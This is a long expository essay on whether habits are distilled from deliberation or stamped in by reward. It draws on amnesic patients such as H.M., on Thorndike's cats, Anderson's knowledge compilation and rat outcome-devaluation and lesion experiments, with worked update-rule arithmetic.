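# Habit learning without a deliberative teacher: amnesic patients, animals and direct reinforcement

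## The claim that habits are stored deliberation, and what would count against it

In psychology and neuroscience, a habit is a gradually learned response that a situation triggers and that persists after the person or animal has stopped wanting its outcome. Bayley, Frascino and Squire (2005), in *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness*, studied a man with profound amnesia who, after long practice, picked the right object from each pair although he could not recall learning which one it was. According to a 2005 release from the researchers' university, UCSD, when someone asked how he knew, he pointed to his head and answered that "somehow or another the hand goes for it".

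One view holds that habits are stored deliberation. To deliberate is to choose by working out and comparing the consequences of possible actions, which takes time and effort. A commuter in a new city studies the map, compares the tram with the bus and chooses the tram. By the second month she takes the tram without thinking about it. On this view, she now has a cached policy, a stored mapping from situation to action that she uses without working out consequences at the time, and its contents came from her earlier deliberation. The man with amnesia is an awkward case for this view because he could not remember, from one session to the next, the facts about the objects that a deliberate choice would need.

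Engineers build habits that store deliberation on purpose, using a method called distillation. They train a fast policy to reproduce the choices or values that a slower deliberative process produced. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) turns a program that plans its actions into a model that acts without planning. This model generates a few candidate actions (five were enough), scores them and takes the best.

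The existence of a cached policy does not show that deliberation produced it, though. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes direct optimisation, which searches for the best answer on the spot, from amortised optimisation, in which a system learns a mapping beforehand and then uses it to answer with little computation. In the post's basic description, the learner receives situations paired with successful solutions, which sound much like a planner's worked answers. But the post also counts ordinary reward learning as amortised, and there the reward only adjusts the stored policy, without supplying a solution.

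### Every habit, most habits, some habits

People who say that habits are stored deliberation may mean that every cached policy is distilled from deliberation, or that most are, or that some are. Sound evidence of a single rat or patient with a cached policy that no deliberation produced would refute the first version, however odd the laboratory task.

Even fifty laboratory counterexamples would not refute the claim that most habits are stored deliberation. That claim is about proportions, so testing it requires a fair sample of habits, and the laboratory cases come from experiments designed to prevent deliberation. Useful evidence would come from everyday habits in people with intact brains, chosen without regard to how they began and followed from the first performance. Researchers would then have to interfere with deliberation during the early repetitions, say with a distracting second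 task, and see whether more than half of the habits failed to form or came out different. They would also have to decide whether to count habits or performances, since a person may have few habits that began in thought but perform those few a hundred times a day.

The claim that some habits are stored deliberation is so weak that it is hard to deny. The commuter's habit seems enough to prove it, although even in her case deliberation may only have got her to the tram stop the first time, and the pleasure of arriving early may then have reinforced the habit. Habit can also shape deliberation. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) proposes a framework in which planning searches only among actions that habit already makes available. For example, someone who wants to move a mug plans where it should go and grips it the way she always does.

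### Memory, amnesia and two ways of choosing

Most of the human evidence comes from people who have lost one kind of memory and kept others. Declarative memory is memory for facts and events that a person can consciously recall and report, such as the capital of Peru or yesterday's lunch. New declarative memories depend on the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of each temporal lobe that includes the hippocampus and the surrounding cortex. Neuroscientists learned this from the patient H.M., whose surgeon removed tissue there to relieve his seizures. Scoville and Milner reported H.M.'s memory loss in 1957, and by the end of the following decade researchers had found that he could still learn some things (Reber, 2013, *The neural basis of implicit learning and memory*).

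H.M. had anterograde amnesia, the loss of the ability to form new declarative memories after brain damage. Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before the damage. Both concern long-term memory. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia*, a review, describes short-term memory as holding some four to seven items for seconds to minutes, long enough to keep a telephone number in mind on the way to the phone. Working memory is the related ability to hold such items and use them. Patients with anterograde amnesia can often do this quite normally, which matters for judging what help they had in learning habits.

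Much habit learning depends on the striatum, which receives dopamine signals and is the input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain. *Common oscillatory mechanisms across multiple memory systems* links the striatum to skilled movements, such as a set sequence of hand movements, and to stimulus-response associations, particularly after enough training to make the behaviour habitual.

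Reber warns against concluding that whatever an amnesic patient learns, the striatum learned. Intact learning after damage to the medial temporal lobe shows that the learning does not depend on that region, but not where in the brain it took place. He adds that nobody has found a patient with the opposite pattern, in whom damage abolished every form of unconscious learning but spared conscious memory. He proposes that unconscious learning has no single location, because circuits all over the brain adjust with use.

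Learning theory also distinguishes model-free from model-based choice. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) gives the usual account. A model-free learner estimates from experience the average reward each action has brought, stores these values in a kind of table, and favours actions with high values. A model-based learner learns what leads to what and which outcomes are rewarding, then computes an action's value by searching through that model. Looking up a stored value takes less computation than searching, but stored values are slow to reflect changes in the world. If a driver hears on the radio that the bridge is closed, her model-based system can choose another road before she leaves the house, whereas a purely model-free system would keep sending her to the bridge until enough delays had lowered the value of going that way.

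### Thorndike's rival idea

A precursor of the model-free learner is the law of effect, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike developed from experiments with cats, dogs and chicks. He published the experiments as a monograph in 1898 and reprinted them in *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911). He put a hungry cat in a box about 20 inches long, left food in sight outside, and timed how long the cat took to get out by some simple act such as clawing a loop of cord. A cat new to the box clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until it happened to work the mechanism. In box A, where the loop hung at the front, cat 12 took 160 seconds the first time, then 30, 90 and 60. On the last of 24 trials it took 7 seconds. Thorndike proposed that the pleasure of success "stamped in" the one impulse that had worked, while the useless ones gradually died away.

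Thorndike opened box Z whenever the cat inside licked itself (for other cats, whenever it scratched itself). Nothing about licking suggests that it would open a door, so a cat could not have worked out the answer from how the box was built. The cats still learned it, and soon licked themselves almost as soon as they were inside. Over time the lick shrank to a turn of the head and a flick or two of the tongue, and Thorndike said he did not know why. But the box does not rule out every kind of planning, because a cat that had noticed only that licking comes before release would have a very small model of what leads to what.

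By 1911 Thorndike had a general law. He wrote that, of several responses to a situation, those closely followed by satisfaction will, "other things being equal, be more firmly connected with the situation", and that discomfort weakens the connection. He expected that a cat whose door opened one second after it turned a button would learn quickly, and that one whose door opened after 500 seconds would almost certainly never learn. He also proposed a law of exercise, under which a response grows stronger in proportion to how often the animal has made it in that situation.

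Thorndike argued that these two laws account for all learning, not just some habits, and he denied outright that inference creates a bond between situation and response. A single counterexample would refute his claim, just as one would refute the claim that every habit is distilled from deliberation, and both could be false. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, raised the best-known objection to Thorndike's claim in the 1940s. Rats that had explored a maze for days without finding food in it made far fewer errors as soon as food appeared. Tolman argued that they had been building a map of the maze without any reward to reinforce their responses.

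### Two rules with the same curve

The two ideas are easier to compare as arithmetic. Direct reinforcement trains a policy by the reward that follows its own actions, with no other process supplying the right answer. Let V be the stored value of a response, r the reward that follows it, and α (alpha) a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each trial,

V ← V + α(r − V).

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. V changes a lot after a surprising reward and not at all after a fully expected one.

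In distillation the target is the planner's choice. Let H be the probability that the habit system, left to itself, would produce the action, and let π (pi) be the probability that the planner gives to it. Then

H ← H + α(π − H).

*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) bases its account of habit on a rule of this kind. The habit policy learns from the mismatch between the actions it predicts and those the controlling policy dictates.

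Suppose the learner makes the response on three trials and receives a reward of 1 each time. The planner is certain of the action, so π = 1. Both stores start at zero, and α = 0.1.

| Trial | Direct reinforcement (V) | Distillation (H) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.10 | 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.19 | 0.10 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.19) = 0.271 | 0.19 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.19) = 0.271 |

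The columns keep matching as long as the reward continues and the planner stays certain. After n trials both equal 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and both pass 0.9 on trial 22. If only nine trials in ten are rewarded, V fluctuates around 0.9, and a planner who gives the action a probability of 0.9 brings H to the same level. Because V is a value and H is a probability, they predict the same behaviour only if the probability of responding equals V, which is an ordinary assumption.

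A third rule fits as well. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes theories in which the target is the action the learner has just performed, whatever its result. That target is 1 on every trial in the table, so repetition alone also gives 0.10, 0.19 and 0.271. This rule is close to Thorndike's law of exercise, and what it produces is now called a value-free habit.

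To tell the rules apart, an experimenter has to make the planner's choices diverge from the reward. Suppose that on a fourth trial the reward fails to arrive, but the planner has reason to think this is a temporary fault and still chooses the action. V falls to 0.244 and H rises to 0.344. Real experiments are harder to interpret, because experimenters cannot observe π directly and the planner's choices mask the habit. While the planner controls behavior, performance may be excellent from the second trial on, with H still at 0.10. A slow learning curve like cat 12's does not rule out a planner, because a planner that was slow to discover which act opened the door would produce much the same curve.

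Researchers are still working on this problem in people. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants, from the kind of task that researchers routinely model with reward-prediction errors. A fast working-memory process combined with a slower, habit-like associative process explained the learning best, and she concluded that neither was reinforcement learning in the standard sense. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, also question whether a few running totals of past reward are enough to explain what people choose next.

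### Three tests and four possible teachers

The curve cannot settle the matter, so we need to answer three questions about how the learning happened in each of the following cases: whether a teacher was absent, whether the subject learned a cached policy, and what did the teaching.

A teacher here means any process other than reward that supplies the learner with the right action. In the stored-deliberation view, the teacher is planning. Verbal instruction can also be a teacher, and it can work fast. *Distinct fronto-striatal couplings reveal the double-faced nature of response–outcome relations* reports signs of early habit-like traces after people had practised each instructed response only eight times. The traces appeared in the coupling between the lateral prefrontal cortex and the putamen, a part of the striatum, and the researchers took them to be precursors of habits that longer practice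 might complete. One advantage of studying rats is that they cannot be taught by verbal instruction.

Short-term memory is a less obvious teacher. A person who remembers that the left-hand key paid well a few seconds ago can press it again, and each correct press is practice for whatever slower system is learning underneath. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, from 2026, caught this sort of memory looking like gradual learning. People chose repeatedly among four keys for rewards of 1 to 100 points, and a computer search produced programs that described their choices. The programs seemed to update the chosen key's value by a prediction error. When the researchers simplified them, it turned out that the latest reward could just replace the old value, which is the rule for V with α set to 1. (The values of the keys that people had not chosen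 did change gradually.)

Of the ways deliberation could train habits, offline replay, the reactivation of past experience when the learner is not acting, is the hardest to observe. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a 2019 review, discusses a computational scheme called Dyna, in which a model-based system simulates choices and the model-free system learns from them as though they had happened. In principle, planning could train an animal's habits this way while the animal is resting. Ruling out planning at the moment of choice therefore doesn't rule out planning at other times.

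It is harder to show that a habit formed without deliberation than to show that the subject cannot describe any. A healthy person who cannot explain a choice may have had a reason while learning and since forgotten it, and in healthy people conscious and unconscious learning usually happen together. This is why evidence from amnesic patients, and from animals with damage to particular parts of the brain, matters so much.

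A subject can appear to have learned a cached policy without having done so. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (2025) describes people who repeat last week's decision because they remember it and don't want to think it through again. Like people acting from habit, they are slow to respond when the outcome loses its value. This complicates the standard test for habit, outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes a reward unwanted after training and then checks, without delivering the reward, whether the subject still acts to get it. But remembering a past decision requires declarative memory, so severe amnesia rules out this explanation where devaluation alone might not.

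A teacher can be present without contributing to the learning. Ruling out all four teachers doesn't show that reward trained the habit either, because repetition alone could have strengthened the response. The man whose hand went to the right object made the same reach many times, and on the trials that counted he was also correct. If short-term memory and replay cannot explain his score, his case refutes the claim that every cached policy comes from deliberation. It supports Thorndike's law of effect only if being correct, and not just repeating the reach, trained the response.

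## 1962 to 1982: amnesic patients learn motor skills

In 1962, the Montreal psychologist Brenda Milner published the first experiment in which a person with amnesia learned a skill without remembering the practice. Her only subject was H.M., whose name was Henry Molaison. He had a 17-year history of epilepsy that medication did not control, as Corkin recounts in *The Nature of Amnesia* (2013). In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the neurosurgeon William Scoville operated on both of his medial temporal lobes. According to Macmillan's *Dissociating Memory Circuits*, a textbook section, Scoville removed the front part of the hippocampus, the amygdala (a neighbouring structure involved in emotion) and the cortex next to them.

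The operation reduced H.M.'s generalised convulsions from more than 50 a year, a rate he had suffered for 11 years, to one every two or three years, according to a 14-year follow-up, *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968). But *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) had already reported that he could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom.

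His general intelligence survived the operation. His IQ was 104 shortly before it and 118 in 1962, when he scored only 64 on a comparable memory scale. He could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, a little low for someone of his intelligence but better than before the operation. In the late 1960s he spent his weekdays at a rehabilitation centre, where his tasks included mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames. After six months he could not describe the work, the building or the route there.

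### Drawing in a mirror

Milner asked H.M. to trace a star in the gap of about half an inch between two five-pointed stars, one drawn inside the other. A screen hid the paper, so he had to watch his hand in a mirror. The mirror reverses how the hand's movements look, and almost everyone does badly at first. H.M. made 30 attempts over three days. His errors fell within each day and from one day to the next, and by the end he could trace the star fluently, though he did not remember having done it before.

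Milner reported no control subjects, so her experiment could not show whether H.M. learned as fast as other people. In *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) compared patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease to healthy people. The patients recalled and recognised little of the training, but they acquired the skill and kept it over 24 hours as well as the healthy people did. H.M. kept it for a year. The patients also showed the usual benefit from practice when they traced a different pattern, so they had learned something more general than one sequence of hand movements.

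### Where H.M. improved and where he lagged

Suzanne Corkin, then at MIT, tested H.M. on three more motor tasks and published the results in 1968. In rotary pursuit, he had to keep a stylus on a small target on a rotating turntable. In bimanual tracking, he had to follow two moving tracks at once, one with each hand. In the tapping task, he had to tap with a stylus as quickly as he could. He improved at all three with practice. But McDougle, Wilterson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revisiting the Role of the Medial Temporal Lobe in Motor Learning* that, except in simple repetitive tapping, he learned slowly and erratically and levelled off below the controls. They think researchers have paid too little attention to this.

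There are at least two explanations for the gap. One is that H.M.'s low scores had little to do with memory. He was generally slow at anything involving a pencil, and his cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, had shrunk, probably because of the drug he took for epilepsy. Results from the 1990s fit this explanation well. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 other amnesic patients and 66 controls, and all 28 patients learned rotary pursuit normally. One of them, Boswell, had among the worst declarative learning on record, but he learned and retained motor skills as well as matched controls did.

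McDougle and colleagues favour the other explanation, that the medial temporal lobe normally helps people choose what to do in a motor task, even though some learning goes on without it. They tested L.S.J., a woman who had lost nearly all of her hippocampus on both sides. She improved at reaching tasks, but tended to do worse than controls. Then she had to move a picture of a helicopter across a grid of 25 squares with keys that moved it in arbitrary directions. The start and the goal were always the same, so in principle she had only to learn a sequence of six key presses, but she failed completely. (H.M., too, failed in later tests to learn which object of a pair to choose.)

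H.M. was also very bad at learning routes. Milner and colleagues describe a maze of metal bolt-heads on a wooden board, through which he had to find and remember a path with 28 choice points while a counter clicked at every wrong move. Control subjects master it in fewer than 25 trials, but H.M. showed no improvement in 215 trials over three days. In another maze, which he felt with a stylus but could not see, his errors did not fall in 80 trials, although he got faster because he was learning how to move through the maze, even though he did not learn the route.

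The researchers then shortened the mazes until the turns fitted within his immediate memory span. He needed 155 trials to master the smallest visual maze, but relearned it with much less effort up to six days later. The practice did not help him with a slightly longer version. Milner and colleagues concluded that motor skill was probably the least affected of his remaining abilities, and they suspected that his small amounts of other learning depended on tissue Scoville had not removed.

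### Reading words backwards

Tracing and tracking rely mostly on hand movements, so in 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire used mirror reading to test whether amnesia spares only the learning of movements. In mirror reading, people read aloud groups of three words shown in mirror image. One patient, N.A., had a stab wound in the base of the brain. Others had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition, or temporary memory loss after electroconvulsive therapy.

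The patients practised on three days and came back about three months later. Some groups of words appeared repeatedly and others only once. Speed on the words that appeared once measures the skill, because readers could not remember them from an earlier trial. The patients sped up on these words at the same rate as the controls, and they still had the skill three months later. The controls read the repeated words faster still because they remembered them, and the patients benefited less from the repetition. The patients were also poor at recognising the words afterwards and at remembering the sessions.

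Cohen and Squire described the difference as one between knowing how and knowing that. Their experiment matters for the stored-deliberation view because mirror reading seems as likely as any skill to begin as conscious reasoning and get faster with repetition. A beginner identifies the reversed letters one by one and guesses the word.

### Anderson's account of how facts become skills

Most psychologists who studied skill in these years thought that learning a skill began with understanding the task. Paul Fitts described three stages of skill learning in 1964, and *Human Performance* (1967), which he wrote with Michael Posner, made them well known. In the cognitive stage, the learner understands the task well enough to make a rough attempt, often talking himself through it. In the associative stage, he finds and removes his mistakes, and stops talking himself through the task. In the autonomous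 stage, he keeps improving slowly, sometimes indefinitely.

Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, turned this description into a mechanism, which is the earliest detailed form of the claim that habits are stored deliberation. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, had built a computer model of thought called ACT, which holds facts in a declarative store and acts through productions, rules of the form "if the situation is such and such, do this". In his theory, a beginner has no productions for a skill, only facts, which general problem-solving rules look up and apply one at a time. Anderson applied this to every skill, writing that knowledge in a new domain "always starts out in declarative form".

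He thought this was a safe way to build a mind. A production controls behaviour directly, so a bad one can do great damage, whereas a person can check a fact before relying on it. He imagined telling a gullible child that if you want something, you can assume it has happened. A child who learned this as a production would never try to get anything, but one who learned it as a fact would come to little harm, since they would soon notice that it was false.

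Practice then converts the facts into productions, by a process that Anderson called knowledge compilation. Suppose you want to call Mary, whose number is 432-2815. At first you might use two general rules, which would work for any telephone number:

1. If the goal is to dial a number, and a certain digit comes first in it, dial that digit.
2. If you have just dialled one digit, and another comes after it in the number, dial that one.

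Each time you use these rules, you have to retrieve Mary's number from long-term memory and keep it in mind. The first part of compilation, composition, merges rules that follow one another into a single rule, which here dials the first two digits in one step. You still need to keep the number in mind. The second part, proceduralization, replaces the rule's general references to the first and second digits of a number with the digits retrieved from memory. The new rule is to dial 4 and then 3 if the goal is to dial Mary's number. With more calls, the process continues until a single rule dials all of 432-2815 when that is the goal.

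In Anderson's formula for the speed of this process, N productions become Naⁿ after n rounds of practice, where a is the proportion each round leaves. If every neighbouring pair merges each time, a is one half, and seven steps for seven digits shrink to about four, then two, then one. If some pairs fail to merge, a is higher. Working memory also limits the merging, because everything in a rule's "if" part has to fit into it at once.

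The finished rule is fast and leaves working memory free, but it can dial only Mary's number. This is a clear case of distillation, because the slow process supplied the correct digits and the fast one now reproduces them.

Anderson based the theory partly on high-school students learning geometry. On the first problem that needed a rule for proving two triangles congruent, one student kept rereading the rule, losing his place and fitting it to the diagram piece by piece. A few problems later he named the right rule almost immediately, without repeating its wording. This is good evidence that compilation, or something like it, happens, but much weaker evidence that all skills start as stated rules, since that is how geometry is taught.

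### Could H.M. have compiled the skill within a session?

H.M. had a skill and no memory of learning it, but that alone does not refute Anderson. Anderson allowed for people who can dial a number but can no longer say it, and explained that they had stopped using the fact and forgotten it. He could likewise say that H.M. kept Milner's instruction in working memory while he drew, turned it into productions there and then, and forgot it afterwards. On this account, when Milner told him again the next day, he carried on from the productions he had.

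H.M. could deliberate within a session, as this account requires. He took a card-sorting test in which the examiner changes the correct rule without announcing it, and the subject has to work out the new one from being told "right" or "wrong". In 1962 he completed all six stages without difficulty and rarely kept using an old rule after it had changed. At the end he did not know that he had changed his method. So a person with severe amnesia can deliberate well for several minutes and forget it all afterwards.

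He did not forget everything between sessions. While learning the shortened touch maze, he knew from the first day that he had done the test before, although he thought he had done only "a few" trials. Before trial 81 he said that the stylus, a ballpoint pen, was for writing. Before trial 91 he said it was for tracing the right route with the fewest mistakes. He also closed his eyes without being asked when Milner and colleagues tested touch on his hands, because they had told him to do so in other tests earlier that day.

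The results from these patients rule out a stronger and more natural reading of the stage theory, in which the learner builds up declarative knowledge of the task over days of practice and compiles it along the way. H.M.'s tracing improved across three days, and Cohen and Squire's patients kept their skill for three months, without much declarative knowledge to draw on, so the improvement must have come from something else. The theory can accommodate this if the first minutes of instruction create some crude productions and all later improvement is tuning, which Anderson also included. But then the deliberate part contributes very little of the final skill. The instruction to stay between the lines defines success, but it doesn't specify which way to push the pencil when the mirror shows the line turning towards you.

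The mazes make the defence harder. If H.M. could compile a skill from what he held in mind for a few seconds, he should have been able to compile a route. He could tell from the clicks when a move was wrong, so he could find the right move and keep it in mind while he made the next one, and composition would join the two. He had 215 trials in which to do this. Perhaps compilation needs facts in long-term memory, which would explain the mazes but not the mirror drawing. Or perhaps he could not compile a turn because the bolt-heads look much alike, so nothing in view triggered the right production, whereas the star guides the hand all the time. I don't think the experiments from these years settle which answer is better. They also don't rule out other possible sources of help, such as the coaching H.M. usually had at the start of each session and the gains people make during sleep, which Mylonas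 and colleagues (2024) report require the hippocampus.

### Reaching against a force

*Towards a computational neuropsychology of action* (Krakauer and Shadmehr, 2007) describes a later experiment that showed in more detail what H.M. did and did not retain between sessions. In 1997 Reza Shadmehr, an engineer who studies movement, had H.M. use the handle of a robotic arm to steer a cursor to targets on a screen. After a few minutes the robot began to push his hand off course, and with practice he learned to push back in advance. On occasional trials the robot stopped pushing without warning, and his hand swerved the opposite way because he was still correcting for the force. Researchers call this an after-effect.

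Four hours after leaving for lunch, H.M. said he had never seen the machine and did not know what it was for. The researchers pushed the machine's arm aside and asked him to sit down. He reached for the handle without being told to, pulled it towards him and looked at the screen. When the first target appeared, he showed strong after-effects of the morning's training.

Shadmehr, Brandt and Corkin (1998), in *Time-Dependent Motor Memory Processes in Amnesic Subjects*, studied five people with amnesia, including H.M., and controls of the same age. H.M. did worse than the controls here too, but the after-effects are hard to explain as something he worked out on the spot, because he believed he had never seen the machine and so would have had no reason to push against it.

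It is less clear what taught H.M. A target "exploded" if he reached it in time, and the explosions reminded him of shooting birds as a boy, a memory he retold many times over the two days. Krakauer and Shadmehr suggest that this made the task rewarding, and that when he returned, the sight and feel of the machine made him expect the reward again, which would explain why he reached for the handle. He probably learned to push back from his errors instead. Each time the cursor strayed, he could see which way and how far it had gone, which is far more information than a reward gives. Krakauer and Shadmehr note that damage to the cerebellum often severely impairs learning to predict the results of one's own movements, while damage to the basal ganglia appears to spare it. If so, a good part of the motor learning that survives in amnesia may not involve the striatum or reward.

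They also describe a 2006 experiment by Mazzoni and Krakauer that bears directly on the stored-deliberation view, although its subjects were healthy. People moved a cursor to a target without seeing their hand, and the cursor went 45 degrees anticlockwise of where they aimed. The experimenters told them this and told them to aim 45 degrees clockwise of the target. This worked at once, but people got steadily worse as they went on, and many were frustrated because they could not tell why.

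If the fast system had been learning to copy the deliberate strategy, practice should have made the correct aim more secure. Instead, the movement drifted away from the right answer while π, in the distillation rule, stayed on it. The motor system was correcting the mismatch between where the hand aimed and where the cursor went, even though the strategy had already compensated for it. This shows that at least one kind of motor learning is not trained by the planner. Someone who holds that habits are stored deliberation could reply that habits concern the choice of an action, not the fine adjustment of a movement.

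### Skill and habit

That reply has some force against all the evidence from these two decades. A habit, in the sense used here, persists when the person no longer wants its outcome. Milner counted errors, Corkin measured how well H.M. kept up with a target, and Cohen and Squire timed reading. None of them tested what happened when the outcome lost its value, and a fast, accurate skill can still depend entirely on what the person wants, as it does for a good typist who can stop typing at will.

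H.M.'s reach for the robot's handle comes closest to a habit, since the sight of the machine set it off and he could not say why he did it. Krakauer and Shadmehr guess, but did not test, that he would have been reluctant to touch the handle again if the first session had paired it with an electric shock. Reluctance would have shown only that he could learn from a bad outcome he had felt at the handle. The test for habit requires changing the value of the outcome away from the machine, and then seeing whether he still reaches for the handle.

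## 1981 to 2005: rats form habits from reward, with and without a planning system

In 1981 two Cambridge psychologists, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, trained rats to press a lever for food, made the food unpleasant to them in a place without the lever, and then tested whether they would still press it. Nobody gave H.M. a comparable test in the robot-handle experiment. Adams had reported a year earlier that this change to the food did not affect pressing, but in the 1981 experiment it did. Most later research on habits in animals uses some version of this experiment.

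### How outcome devaluation works

The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food, such as sucrose pellets. Then, with the lever out of reach, the experimenter lets the rat eat some pellets and soon afterwards injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few such pairings, the rat stops eating the pellets. The experimenter then returns it to the lever, now with no food delivered, and counts how often it presses.

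He switches off the food because otherwise he could not tell a planner from a creature of habit. Suppose that training has brought V, the stored value of pressing, to 0.9. V changes only after a press, and the rat pressed nothing on the day it fell ill, so V is still 0.9 when the lever comes back. A rat that relied on V alone would press as hard as ever. A rat that knows that pressing produces sucrose pellets, and that sucrose pellets are now disgusting, can put the two together and stop. If pressing still delivered pellets, V would fall as soon as the first rat tasted one, and the two rats would soon behave alike. (Without food V falls too, but more slowly and in every group, so experimenters keep the test short and compare the rats with controls.)

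Sickness might also make a rat sluggish or put it off eating in general. Adams and Dickinson controlled for this with two kinds of pellet. Each rat earned one kind by pressing and received the other free. They then paired the earned kind with illness in some rats and the free kind in others, so every rat had been ill after eating. The rats that had turned against the earned pellets pressed less than the others. Under Thorndike's law of effect they should have pressed just as much, because in his theory the animal learns nothing about what the response produces.

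Rats do not always know that a food has become worth less to them. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, confirmed an earlier finding that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on how much they pressed a lever in a test without food, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they were not very hungry. A rat without this experience could still be planning, but with an out-of-date value for the pellets. Persistence in the test is therefore evidence of habit only if the rat has had a chance to learn the food's new value.

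### More practice, and a different schedule

Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. After 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less once he had made the pellets unpleasant, but after 500 they pressed as often as rats that still liked the pellets. Most people have this result in mind when they say that practice turns actions into habits.

The following year, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that the way the rat earns its food also matters. On a ratio schedule, the food depends on the number of presses. On an interval schedule, it becomes available after a certain time, and the next press collects it. After devaluation, rats trained on a ratio schedule pressed less, but rats trained on an interval schedule did not.

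Dickinson's explanation was that a rat learns that pressing causes food by noticing that pressing more brings more food. On a schedule that delivers a pellet on average once in 20 presses, a rat that presses 10 times a minute gets a pellet every two minutes, and a rat that presses 20 times a minute gets one every minute. On a schedule where a pellet becomes available on average 60 seconds after the rat collects the last one, a rat that presses at random moments 10 times a minute takes about 6 seconds to collect an available pellet, so it gets one every 66 seconds. At 20 presses a minute it takes about 3 seconds, so it gets one every 63 seconds. Doubling its pressing brings only about 5 per cent more food, so the rat has little chance to notice that food depends on pressing.

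The same explanation accounts for Adams's result with 500 presses. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what happens when it presses less. The explanation also predicts that very long training on a ratio schedule might not produce a habit, and there is good evidence for this. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats pressed for alcohol that arrived on average every third press. After 50 sessions, and again after at least 100, they pressed much less if they had just had alcohol than if they had just had sucrose. This effect weakened over time in some rats and strengthened in others.

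The shift from goal-directed pressing to habit is less regular than textbooks suggest. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla gave rats extra training on several responses, each earning a different food, and found that the rats stayed sensitive to devaluation. Habits can also form very fast. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box at the start of each trial, which gave 13 rats a clear signal to press. They were sensitive to devaluation after one session but not at the next test, after six.

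Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found habit-like pressing early in training, before the rats showed signs of planning. Rats on a 60-second interval schedule kept pressing for the devalued food after 2 days of training, pressed less after 8 days, and kept pressing again after 16. Each group had only 10 or 11 rats. Early pressing was also not yet specific to the trained lever, so it may have been more like excited pawing than a habit. Still, the pattern fits poorly with the view that planning always comes before habit.

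### Succession is not teaching

Adams's result is what we would expect if habits are stored deliberation. At first the planner chooses to press because the rat wants food and pressing brings it. Each press gives the habit system another example to copy, so H, the strength of the copied habit, rises towards π, the planner's probability of pressing. If the experimenter then spoils the food, π drops to nearly zero, but H stays the same at first because the habit system has no examples of not pressing. A rat with a strong enough H will keep pressing.

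The schedule result fits this story less well. Rats on ratio schedules usually press faster than rats on interval schedules, so they give the habit system more examples to copy, yet they are the ones that stay goal-directed. Direct reinforcement in its simplest form does not explain this either. Both rules describe how a habit grows, while Dickinson's account is about the rat's fading knowledge of consequences.

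Adams's result fits both rules, because it shows only that habitual control followed planning. The rats could have learned the habit from the planning system or directly from reward. To find out which, researchers would have to train rats that never had a planning system. They can come close by damaging that system before training starts. If planning teaches the habit, these rats should learn to press slowly or not at all.

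### Rats that never planned

In 1998 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson damaged the prelimbic cortex of rats, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. The rats learned to work for food, but when the experimenters devalued one of two foods, the rats did not favour the action that earned the other.

Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau, at Cardiff, published a fuller experiment in 2003. They injected a toxin that kills neurons into the prelimbic cortex of some rats and into the neighbouring infralimbic cortex of others. A third group had the surgery without the toxin. Each rat then learned to press one lever for pellets in one box and another lever for sugar solution in a very different box. It earned about 500 rewards on one of the levers over 20 sessions, and 50 on the other over five.

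Killcross and Coutureau devalued the food by letting the rat fill up on it rather than by making the rat ill. The rat ate as much as it wanted of one of the two foods for an hour, and was then tested on both levers for 15 minutes each with no food. Two days later they repeated this with the other food. A rat that plans should press less for the food it has just filled up on. The table gives the average pressing rate in the last training session and the test result.

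| Group | Rats | Lever with 50 rewards | Lever with about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 10 | 8.9 presses a minute; sensitive to devaluation | 15.0 presses a minute; insensitive |
| Prelimbic damage | 10 | 6.9 presses a minute; insensitive | 15.3 presses a minute; insensitive |
| Infralimbic damage | 7 | 8.7 presses a minute; sensitive | 14.1 presses a minute; sensitive |

The undamaged rats behaved as Adams would have expected. The rats with prelimbic damage pressed for food they had just filled up on, even after only 50 rewards. The rats with infralimbic damage still chose by the value of the food after 500. All the rats ate plenty of the fresh food and little of the food they had just filled up on, so the groups did not differ because the feeding had worked better in some than in others.

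The training rates matter just as much for the question of whether a planner has to teach the habit. On the second lever, rats with prelimbic damage went from 2.2 presses a minute in their first ratio session to 6.9 in the last. Undamaged rats went from 2.0 to 8.9, a difference between groups well within what chance would produce. So the rats without a working planner learned to press about as well as the others. They also behaved habitually at a stage when undamaged rats were still planning, which suggests that the habit forms from the first sessions in undamaged rats too, but is masked by planning.

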